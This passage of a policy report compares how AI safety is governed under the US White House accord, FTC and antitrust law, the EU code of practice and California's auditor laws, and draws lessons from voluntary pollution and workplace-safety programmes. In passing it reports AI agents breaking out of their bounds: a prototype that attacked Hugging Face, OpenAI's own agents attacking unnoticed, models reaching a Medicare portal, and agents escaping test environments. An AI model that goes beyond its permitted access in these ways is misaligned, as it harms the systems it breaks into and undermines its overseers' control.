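The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They accepted that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026), reads this as a refusal to support legislation immediately.

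The accord covers training as well as release, so it would apply to a research prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face. This is an improvement on arrangements that begin shortly before a launch. But OpenAI already had monitoring, security staff and a board safety committee in July, and they did not prevent the attack. Crowell & Moring points out that many developers already have internal safety teams, so the outside auditor is probably the largest change for them.

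How much an auditor adds will depend on details the accord leaves open. An auditor could spend months attacking a company's test environment or a week confirming that the company has a written monitoring policy, and either might count as an independent assessment. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says there is no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method.

None of the four layers requires a company to tell the government anything. If an auditor found that agents could escape a test environment, the finding would go to the company's board, which would have to make sure the problem was fixed. CAISI and any competitor with the same fault might never hear of it. The 2023 commitments were vaguer about internal controls, but they included sharing safety information with governments.

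The document also had no deadline, penalty or named monitor. Trump called it "morally binding", and Hindustan Times reported that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. The government had less say over the work than in any of the other American arrangements, because the companies would choose their own auditors and write the standards together, and their own boards would judge whether they had done enough.

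Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for standards across the industry. Supporters can argue that companies know best how their training systems work, and that detailed federal rules would soon be out of date. That is a reasonable case for letting engineers design the controls, but a less persuasive one for letting each company decide privately whether its controls are good enough, particularly after OpenAI failed that summer to notice an attack by its own agents.

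Congress could settle the matter by law. Opponents blocked a Senate bill that would have made reviews mandatory, but in October Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring says shares many of the accord's principles, including strong internal risk management and independent evaluation. Companies that have already built the four layers would find such a law cheaper to comply with, so they might support it, or they might argue that it is no longer necessary.

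### When a broken promise is deception

The government can't enforce the accord as a contract, but because the companies made their promises in public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be able to act if they break them. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC's 1983 policy treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is important enough to affect their choices.

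The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2012, for example, Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about who could see their information. The settlement included a binding order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

A similar case over AI safety might involve a developer that tells customers an independent auditor checks the controls on its agents, and a hospital that buys the product partly for that reason. If the developer never hired an auditor, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. If the auditor saw only records that the developer had selected, the case would be much harder, because the developer could reply that it had never promised to show the auditor everything.

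Vague promises are therefore safer for a company than precise ones. The FTC can check a company's conduct against a detailed audit plan it has published, but a company that promises only "robust" controls can defend almost anything it does. A company that promises nothing runs the least risk. The threat of a deception case could encourage companies that have made commitments to be honest, but it could also lead their lawyers to weaken future commitments.

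The FTC would find it difficult to punish a company in this way for staying silent about an incident. A misleading omission can be deceptive, but a company that never promised to report break-ins to the government breaks no promise by keeping one secret. The FTC would have to show that the silence misled customers about something that mattered to them, not just that officials at a testing centre wanted the information.

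The remedy also comes late. The FTC usually has to investigate first, and a first violation often leads to an order about the company's future conduct instead of a fine. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not use its most common legal route to recover money for consumers. An order can still be valuable because breaking it can bring a large fine, as it did for Facebook. But it cannot undo a break-in, and it may arrive after the company has replaced the model several times.

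An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. This does not mean the FTC has accused any of them of deception, and it is unclear whether the investigation concerns promises the companies made. The officials in charge also have other reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. The group reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

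Ferguson may therefore have to decide whether to take legal action against companies whose success he is also supposed to promote. His position could help him better understand what they promised, but a company could also hope that its friends in the White House would protect it. State attorneys general are a partial safeguard because they can enforce their own states' laws against deception and don't answer to the president. Crowell & Moring lists them among the officials who are investigating AI companies more aggressively.

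### Competitors that set standards together

Regular meetings between rivals also create a legal problem, because American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a joint technical standard against any harm to competition, but they are much harsher on agreements between competitors to limit what they sell.

Agreeing on how an auditor should test whether agents can escape would probably be acceptable. Agreeing not to release any new model before March would be far riskier, even if every company believed the delay would make its model safer. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. Amodei had called for slower development in September, with public support from Altman and Elon Musk.

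Even with the president's signature, the accord could not by itself exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge and tacit approval of the oil companies' joint programme would not have given the companies immunity. Congress could create an exemption for safety agreements.

Pausing together would remove the companies' fear that a competitor will race ahead, which was the reason Anthropic gave for weakening its own pledge to pause. But it is also the kind of cooperation that would worry antitrust lawyers most. The companies could share the technical causes of a break-in with less antitrust risk if they left out prices, customers and launch dates.

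Even an ordinary safety standard can harm competition. If the six signatories agreed on an audit standard that cost $20 million to meet, Google would hardly notice the expense, while a start-up might have to give up its model. The signatories could reduce this danger by publishing drafts and letting smaller developers, customers and independent researchers take part. NIST could also run the meetings through its consortium. The companies would lose some control over the standard, but outsiders could more easily tell whether a rule was meant to improve safety or to keep out competitors.

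### The first dates

The Super Intelligence Force has a broader job than overseeing the accord. Trump also asked it to keep the United States ahead in AI and to deal with consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Besides Ferguson, its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department or NIST, even though NIST's CAISI has experience with developers. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due at the start of February 2027.

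On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and agreed on deadlines, which the accord had lacked. CNA's list of those present includes SpaceX in place of xAI, the Musk company that had signed. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will monitor its models for unexpected access to other systems. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on their compliance.

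These dates make it easier to check whether companies are keeping to the accord, for example by hiring an auditor by the end of the year. The promise about the board committee is weaker because it uses the word "aim", and a short meeting would satisfy it. The announced milestones also do not include publishing the auditors' findings or sending them to CAISI. If a company names its auditor and releases the terms of the engagement, outsiders could at least learn whether the auditor may examine models during training and whether the company can stop it from reporting its findings.

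## Voluntary codes backed by binding law in the EU and California

The companies that signed the White House accord chose their own auditors and promised nothing that a regulator could directly enforce. The European Union and California also leave companies some choice, but within binding law. EU law sets safety duties, and a voluntary code offers one way to meet them. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In September 2026 it began setting up a system of approved auditors that developers can choose to use.

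### How the EU code works

Since 2 August 2025 the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Most must document their models and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce any "systemic risks", protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act describes these duties only briefly, so an engineer could not tell from it what counts as an adequate test.

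The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how providers can meet their legal duties, in separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. TechInformed reports that a provider that does not sign has the same duties but must show in some other way that it meets them. For example, a company that signed follows the code's procedure to assess whether its model could help with cyberattacks, and officials mainly check that it did so. A company that did not sign has to design its own procedure and persuade officials that it is good enough.

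The AI Act applies whether or not a company signs the code, so a company that refuses would still have to do most of the same testing. It is therefore choosing between two ways of proving that it obeys the law, unlike the firm in the economists' model, which accepts an agreement to avoid a law.

The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. A signatory writes a framework that explains how it will identify risks and what level of risk it will accept. It must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. Before release, the company reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, on why the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, the company has to reduce it before going ahead.

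The company sets its own limits, as under the Seoul commitments, but here it must justify them to officials. It must also normally let outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

The chapter also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident. A company has two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI took at least ten days to tell the Australian government that its models had accessed a Medicare portal. The code might not have covered that incident because it happened outside the EU, but a similar one in Europe could show whether a fixed deadline makes companies report sooner.

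### Who wrote the code

The AI Office opened the drafting in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. According to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 13 independent experts drew up the code. They published drafts in November, December and March, and the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Participants commented on each draft and discussed it in working groups, but the experts decided what to change. Model developers also attended separate workshops with the experts.

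Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called the code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" in a statement quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. The drafting process meets several of Ansell and Gash's criteria for collaborative governance, because a public body started a formal process on a matter of public policy and private parties took part directly. But participants had no vote on the text, and nearly 1,000 people could hardly have reached a consensus. The Commission and the member states then judged whether the code was adequate. For most participants, the process was closer to a thorough consultation than to a joint decision.

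The developers' workshops may have come closer to bargaining. They had a practical purpose, since the developers knew which tests were feasible and would have to run them. But in April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that the workshops gave large technology companies privileged access. The third draft, published in March, had moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that companies must always assess to a list they need only consider. This was the kind of change that worried the critics, though the developers may not have caused it.

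The developers had some bargaining power because a voluntary code that none of them signed would have failed. The Commission also had some, because the Act allowed it to impose common rules if the code was not ready or good enough by August 2025. Neither side could be confident of doing better alone, so both had a reason to cooperate.

### Who signed and who refused

By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). An earlier version of the European Commission's online list has 28 names. A later version has 21, plus xAI for the safety chapter alone. It drops eight names and adds one, without explanation. None of the eight is a leading developer. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI remain on the list.

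The number of signatures is a poor measure of the code's effect on safety. Fastweb, an Italian telecommunications company, has signed but is unlikely to train a model powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply. It matters much more whether the few companies with such models have signed. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek have not.

Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). He also pointed to a petition by more than 40 large European businesses for a pause in applying the Act, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. His objection to the code's scope is at least a coherent reason not to sign, because a company that stays out has fewer duties if the code demands more than the law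 does. However, any code that turns a vague duty into specific steps will seem to demand more than the law, and only a court could finally decide which steps the Act requires.

xAI supported the safety chapter but thought that other parts of the code would harm innovation. It could sign one chapter because the code consists of "three separately authored chapters", in the words of the Commission page reproduced in Sidley's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. This flexibility brought in a developer that might otherwise have refused altogether, but it also lets companies pick the chapters they like best.

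Signing the code is not a reliable sign of a company's safety practice. Meta refused to sign it but was among the 12 companies that METR listed in late 2025 as having published safety frameworks. Mistral signed the code but was not on the list. It may have given the AI Office an unpublished framework, since the code does not require companies to publish the full document.

### Enforcement since August 2026

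For the first year, the Commission could not fine developers under these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine them up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Since then it has also been able to demand documents and information, test a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict a model or remove it from the EU market.

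The power to demand information may matter most at first. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute depend on what companies agree to share, while the Commission can fine a company for giving a false or misleading answer to a binding request. It could ask a developer for every test of a model's hacking ability, including those left out of the developer's safety report. Officials still have to know what to ask for, so a full answer isn't guaranteed, but the threat of a fine makes concealment riskier.

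It is still unclear whether signing brings easier treatment. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. There is some support for this in the Act, which requires the Commission to take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine. But the Commission has had its full powers for only four months, which is too short to show a pattern.

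A fair test would compare how officials respond when a signatory and a non-signatory make similar mistakes. Comparing the two groups' safety records would be less useful, because companies that already had good safety practices may have been more likely to sign. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all published safety frameworks before the code existed, so not everything they do well can be attributed to it.

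### California's approved auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two linked laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates everyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law, while SB 813 creates an optional higher status for auditors with expertise in AI risks. A 2025 law, SB 53, already required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An auditor could, for example, check whether a company ran all the tests it promised in its framework.

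AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or carrying out such audits from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The auditor must give the audited company a report with the results, possible remedies for any deficiencies and a description of anything the auditor could not examine. That description would make it harder for a company to pass off an audit of selected records as a full one. But the law does not require the company to publish the report or send it to the state.

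SB 813 lets the agency designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider an applicant's technical skill, methods and independence. It must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding sources, but not on its findings at particular companies.

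Neither law requires developers to hire an IVO or undergo any audit. An audit mainly helps a company in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the company's audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law firm's analysis, suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor but describes the exact meaning as unclear. It also advises investors to ask questions if a company has no audit record, so financial pressure might make audits common without a legal duty.

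An audit could also hurt a company in court. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's agents can reach the internet during tests. If the developer ignores the warning and an agent later breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital's lawyers would want to show the jury the audit report. Companies that expect bad findings therefore have a reason to avoid an audit. If the developer instead fixes the fault and someone later sues over a different one, the audit is evidence of care.

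### Giving companies a seat or a hearing

An earlier version of SB 813 would have given companies a formal role in setting standards for auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 813* (2026), describes a seven-member commission for this purpose, with two members from businesses that develop or use AI, one large and one small, and others from universities, civil society and labour.

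The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for fields as different as healthcare and finance. It was also unclear whether the commission's standards would be advisory or would bind companies in practice. The enacted law has no commission. Companies can give their views in the working groups, but the agency decides. This is less collaborative than the draft in terms of who takes part in decisions, although businesses may well have preferred it to a new body with authority over them.

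Other industry groups opposed a separate Californian system altogether. TechNet, a trade association, told the committee that Ohio and Connecticut were developing their own versions and that companies could face incompatible rules. The Business Software Alliance made a similar objection to both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), while OpenAI supported them. SB 813 partly addresses this concern by directing the agency to accept equivalent audits where practicable. Companies would then not have to repeat the same test for each state, though they could still have to meet different standards.

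### Verifiers paid by the companies they check

Both laws let a company choose and pay its own auditor. SB 813 allows an IVO to charge "reasonable market rates" but forbids any payment that depends on the results. Under AB 1405, reasonable pay is not in itself a conflict of interest, but auditors may not assess their own work or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter under audit at the company in the previous 12 months.

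These rules deal with crude sources of bias, such as a bonus for a clean report, but they do less about an auditor's incentive to go easy on a client in order to be hired again. Suppose an auditor has five clients that each pay $2 million a year. If a harsh report drove one of them to a competitor, the auditor would lose a fifth of its income, even though no payment depended on the result.

The law is also lenient about auditors' later employment. Earlier versions of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final text bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the company days later. A longer ban might have made auditors harder to find, because few people have the necessary skills and some might refuse audit work if it kept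 them out of the leading companies.

Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Even an evaluator with its own funding could be reluctant to offend a developer that controls access to the models.

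Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence that changing who hires the auditor can help. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so random assignment may not explain all of the improvement. Rechecking would also be harder for AI, because two competent evaluators can disagree about how dangerous a model is.

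Anthropic has proposed similar safeguards. The committee's analysis quotes Anthropic's call for government or pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. Anthropic also wants evaluators to publish their reviews and to be generally free to criticise a company, as long as they protect confidential information. Both proposals go further than the laws California passed.

### The proposals of November 2026

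Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought forward several deadlines. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) sets deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the IVO criteria and 1 December 2027 for the registry. In the order, he also asked officials to study compulsory measures, and he presented their recommendations on 18 November.

| | Laws signed in September | Recommendations of November |
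|---|---|---|
| Must large developers have outside verification? | No | Yes, during training, development and release |
| Who chooses the verifier? | The company | Possibly the state |
| Who gets the findings? | The company | State regulators, unredacted |
| Can the state order an emergency shutdown? | No | Yes, subject to review by a court |

Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. CalMatters adds that companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the current 15 days. Companies would apparently still pay their auditors, since one recommendation is to add a surcharge to audit fees to fund public computing for AI.

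UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* points out that the recommendations are not binding without legislation. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, but Newsom is about to leave office, so his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to sign them. A shortage of auditors could also slow the plan. In an earlier letter opposing AB 1405, business groups described the AI auditing profession as "virtually non-existent". If only three organisations could assess a model's biological risks, the state would find it hard to suspend one of them for poor work.

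### Whether the law leaves room for collaboration

Once a company has signed the EU code, much of what it does is compliance. It sends reports by a deadline to officials who can punish it. Virkkunen called the code a "collaborative route to compliance", which is fair if "collaborative" refers to the drafting. Companies spent more than nine months commenting on the code because the Act's duties were coming regardless. Six companies signed a one-page accord in the United States, where no comparable federal duty was coming.

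Industry critics worry that the details of voluntary codes will become binding rules that no legislature approved. A code can in effect bind even companies that reject it, because officials may judge any alternative against it. But the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the Californian committee that technical requirements written into a statute might be obsolete before they took effect. It preferred a body of independent experts that could update standards. Such a body would be quicker than a legislature, but developers would still have a strong incentive to influence it.

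Large developers may have had too much access to the experts who drafted the EU code, as civil-society groups complained, even though Meta objected that the resulting code was too demanding. The binding law behind the code gave companies a reason to take part, but it did not give the other participants equal influence.

It could also make companies less open, which is the main argument against compulsory access in Britain too. The AI Office helps developers follow the code but also investigates them, so their engineers might show it less than they show the UK AI Security Institute. California faces the same problem if it makes verification compulsory. Under the September laws, an auditor's findings go to the company, so its staff can speak fairly freely, but the public may never learn them. Under the November proposals, regulators would get the full findings, and staff would know that anything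 they told the auditor could lead to a shutdown order.

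## Voluntary programmes for pollution and workplace safety

Nobody has yet measured whether AI companies that join a safety partnership become safer than companies that stay out. Economists have been asking the same question about voluntary pollution programmes since the 1990s. They can compare members with non-members because many American factories have had to report their toxic emissions every year since 1987, whether or not they belong to a programme. Most of the findings are discouraging, and at least one programme that seemed a clear success may have changed very little.

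### How a useless programme can look good

Comparing members with non-members to test whether a voluntary programme works can mislead badly. In an invented example, an industry has 100 factories. Forty are well managed and each cuts its emissions by 8 tons a year, while the other 60 each cut theirs by 2 tons. The government then starts a programme that does nothing except hand out certificates. Well-managed factories are more likely to join, so members would tend to show larger cuts than non-members even though the programme had no effect on emissions.

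| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Well-managed factories (8 tons each) | 30 | 10 |
| Other factories (2 tons each) | 10 | 50 |
| Average yearly cut | 6.5 tons | 3 tons |

Members cut their emissions by more than twice as much as non-members, although the programme had no effect. This is a selection effect, and a researcher who can tell which factories are well managed can remove it by comparing members with non-members that are equally well managed. Well-managed factories cut 8 tons whether or not they joined, so the difference disappears.

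Researchers usually can't observe good management directly, but they can look at earlier trends. In the year before the programme began, future members also cut 6.5 tons on average and the others 3 tons. The gap was already 3.5 tons, so the programme added nothing. If the programme had reduced pollution by an extra ton a year, members would have cut 7.5 tons after joining and the gap would have grown to 4.5 tons. Subtracting the earlier gap would then give the programme's true effect of one ton.

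This correction fails if something else changes when a firm joins. For example, a company might sign up because it has just ordered cleaner machinery. Heavy polluters may also join to improve their image, and they often still have the cheapest cuts to make, which would also make the programme look better than it is.

### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme in 1991 to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) describes how the agency wrote to the chief executives of about 8,100 companies, starting with the 600 that released the most. Roughly 1,300 agreed to take part. They did not have to accept a numerical target and could drop out without penalty. The EPA offered them little more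 than certificates and good publicity. In a statement that Innes and Sam quote, it also called the programme "enforcement neutral", meaning that inspectors would treat members and non-members alike.

According to the EPA, the country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. But the count started from 1988, so it included three years of cuts made before the programme existed. It also included cuts by companies that never joined.

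Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, made an early attempt to isolate the programme's effect. They studied chemical firms and corrected for some firms being more likely to join, such as those with more to gain from public recognition or from avoiding the costs of regulation. After this correction, members still reduced their releases by more than non-members, though by less than the programme's goal. The study's main weakness is that it covered a single industry and treated each company as a whole, although a company counted as a member even if only one of its factories took part.

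Later studies cast doubt on this result. Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, examined individual plants. She corrected for selection and left out two chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because the Clean Air Act already required companies to phase them out. After these changes, the programme no longer appeared to have reduced emissions in several industries, including chemicals. However, she had no record of which plants had joined, so she had to assume that every plant took part if its parent company did.

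Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, used a broader sample of manufacturing firms from 19 industry groups that the EPA had invited to join in 1991. They found that the programme may have attracted some of the worst polluters, but that the fall in emissions between 1991 and 1995 was an independent trend, not a direct result of the programme. Their data again described whole firms, so they could not separate plants that had made a promise from those that had not.

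Their 2011 study covered 2,034 facilities belonging to 197 publicly owned companies, all of which had joined the programme. It compared facilities that had made their own commitment with those that had not, and found that a facility's commitment made no detectable difference to its releases. This is a strong test of whether the individual commitment mattered, but a weaker test of the programme, because a head office could have responded to the EPA's letter by ordering cuts at all its factories. Both groups would then have improved, and the comparison would have missed it.

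Facility-level data have also produced the opposite result. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) found that participants reduced their releases significantly faster than non-participants, and that the effect looked smaller in data on whole firms. Vidovic and Khanna suggest that one reason for the disagreement is that an earlier facility-level study with a similar finding also included facilities whose parent companies had never joined. That comparison can detect the effect of a company-wide order, but it also reintroduces the differences between companies that join and those that don't.

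The programme may therefore have had a modest effect, but the evidence doesn't support crediting it with anything close to the full 50%. It would have looked much more successful to an evaluator who knew only the national total.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The government was not a partner. The industry's trade association required all of its roughly 180 member companies to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain procedures but set no targets for cutting pollution. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper.

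Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox tested two predictions. Meetings with better-run companies might shame the worst performers and teach them cleaner methods, or companies might adopt the codes only on paper and use their membership to deflect criticism. The researchers followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity, then compared each facility's total with the level expected for its size and type of business.

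Members polluted more than similar companies when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. A second analysis, which compared each firm only with its own earlier record, also found no benefit, though the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant.

The second analysis has an important limit, because it relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Emissions were only one of the programme's concerns, but King and Lenox did not measure whether members had become better prepared for emergencies, since accidents are too rare to reveal much about performance.

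The chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. It improved faster after 1990 than before, but the members' pace did not change. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate the programme's effect.

They concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", and contrasted Responsible Care with peer review in the nuclear industry, which a regulator backed. The trade association later replaced its codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to a defender of the scheme quoted in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King has since argued that effective programmes also have impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules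 (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

### Performance Track

The EPA offered companies more in Performance Track, which it ran from 2000 to 2009 and called its "flagship" voluntary programme. Facilities had to substantially comply with environmental law, operate an environmental management system and set themselves four numerical goals that went beyond the law. In return, the EPA praised them publicly, made them a low priority for routine inspections and relaxed some reporting rules.

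Officials described members as top environmental performers. In *Performance Track's Postmortem*, Coglianese and Nash (2014) tested this claim by examining the membership list, studying how the EPA screened applicants, comparing five members with five similar facilities that had not joined, and surveying about 180 participating and 490 other facilities. The EPA partly funded the research.

Coglianese and Nash found no evidence that members generally outperformed their peers. The clearest difference was that members were more interested in recognition and more likely to seek out government and community groups. For example, 75% of the member facilities surveyed belonged to at least one other voluntary programme, compared with 31% of non-members. Coglianese and Nash called the members "extroverts" and stressed that this did not make them environmental leaders.

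The research provides more evidence about who joined than about the effects of membership. Facilities described their own behaviour in the survey, and five matched pairs are too few to support a general conclusion. Some members may well have been excellent, since the EPA's inspector general found that some, though not all, had better than average records. But the burden of proof lay with the agency, and its design of the programme left it unable to show whether members led their industries.

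The programme also stayed small. It had 547 member facilities when it closed, about a quarter of them from just five organisations, including the US Postal Service. Coglianese and Nash attribute this to what they call a participation paradox. An agency that offers valuable rewards has to justify them by demanding more from applicants, which puts companies off. An agency that sets easy terms can attract more members, but it has less to offer them and can expect less in return.

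Members told the EPA in a 2004 survey that their most important reason for taking part was a "collaborative/amicable relationship" with federal and state agencies. Good relations are weak evidence that a programme gets results, as with the watershed partnerships that looked healthy to their members but disappointed outsiders.

Performance Track was not unusually weak among voluntary programmes. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reports that Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined nine earlier studies of such programmes and found disappointing results for participants overall. Darnall partly blamed weak goals, and noted that companies outside a programme may set themselves harder ones.

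### When companies police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when companies that promise to regulate themselves follow through, using records of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The EPA reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Some facilities that used this policy later improved their compliance, while others' promises were apparently mostly symbolic.

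Facilities were more likely to keep their promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Inspections remind managers that someone may check, and a company that knows its rivals are also being watched has less reason to fear they will undercut it by cheating.

Facilities that promised to police themselves after regulators had explicitly threatened them with penalties were less likely to follow through than those that promised without such a threat. Short and Toffel suggest that a direct threat can crowd out a company's own sense of obligation. Its managers may promise whatever will satisfy the regulator, then lose interest once the threat has passed. Facilities with poor compliance records, which regulators would most like to reform, were also less likely to keep their promises.

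This need not conflict with the economists' model, in which a stronger threat of legislation produces a more demanding agreement. That model explains what a company will agree to, while Short and Toffel studied what happened afterwards. A threat could easily lead more companies to sign an agreement but leave them less committed to carrying it out.

The main weakness of this evidence is that regulators do not choose at random which companies to inspect or threaten. They may have threatened companies that were already less willing to change, and statistical controls can only partly correct for that. Still, the two findings together suggest that regular inspection supports self-regulation better than threats do. They do not support replacing inspections with voluntary promises, because the facilities that kept their promises tended to be the most closely monitored.

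### Safety committees on Californian building sites

California's Cooperative Compliance Program, which began in 1979, took a more collaborative approach to workplace safety. The state stopped routine inspections at a small number of large construction sites. Committees of managers and union representatives took over much of the work, including inspecting the site and handling complaints. State officials stayed in contact with the committees and could still intervene.

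In *Reforming the Workplace*, Rees (1988) used interviews and case studies to find out how the programme's committees worked. He reported that the programme's sites had lower accident rates than comparable projects by the same companies. This comparison helps to rule out the possibility that the participating companies were already safer than others.

It does not fully solve the selection problem, though. The programme relied on large contractors with strong safety departments and on unions able to stand up to management. A company might also have put its best managers on a project that officials were watching closely. With so few sites, a handful of accidents could have changed the comparison.

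The committees could decide what to inspect and what needed fixing, which makes them a better example of collaboration than the pollution programmes. Workers also had a personal interest in finding hazards and, unlike a state inspector, were on site every day. The arrangement would probably have worked less well at a non-union site where a worker who complained could lose their job.

### The federal Voluntary Protection Programs

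The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) started its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) in 1982. To join, a workplace must have a system for managing health and safety, commit to continuous improvement and pass an inspection. OSHA then recognises it publicly and exempts it from routine inspections. The EPA modelled Performance Track on the VPP.

OSHA has long pointed out that the average member of its voluntary programme has an injury rate about half that of its industry. But almost all members hold the highest level of membership, which normally requires a below-average injury rate, so the comparison has a built-in selection effect. A more informative study would follow applicants' injury rates from several years before they joined, alongside those of similar workplaces that did not apply.

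The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the lack of such evidence. In *OSHA's Voluntary Compliance Strategies Show Promising Results* (2004), it advised OSHA to evaluate its voluntary programmes fully before expanding them. OSHA was planning to increase VPP membership from 1,000 workplaces to 8,000, according to Coglianese and Nash, and had already given each regional office a target for new approvals. Membership doubled between 2003 and 2008.

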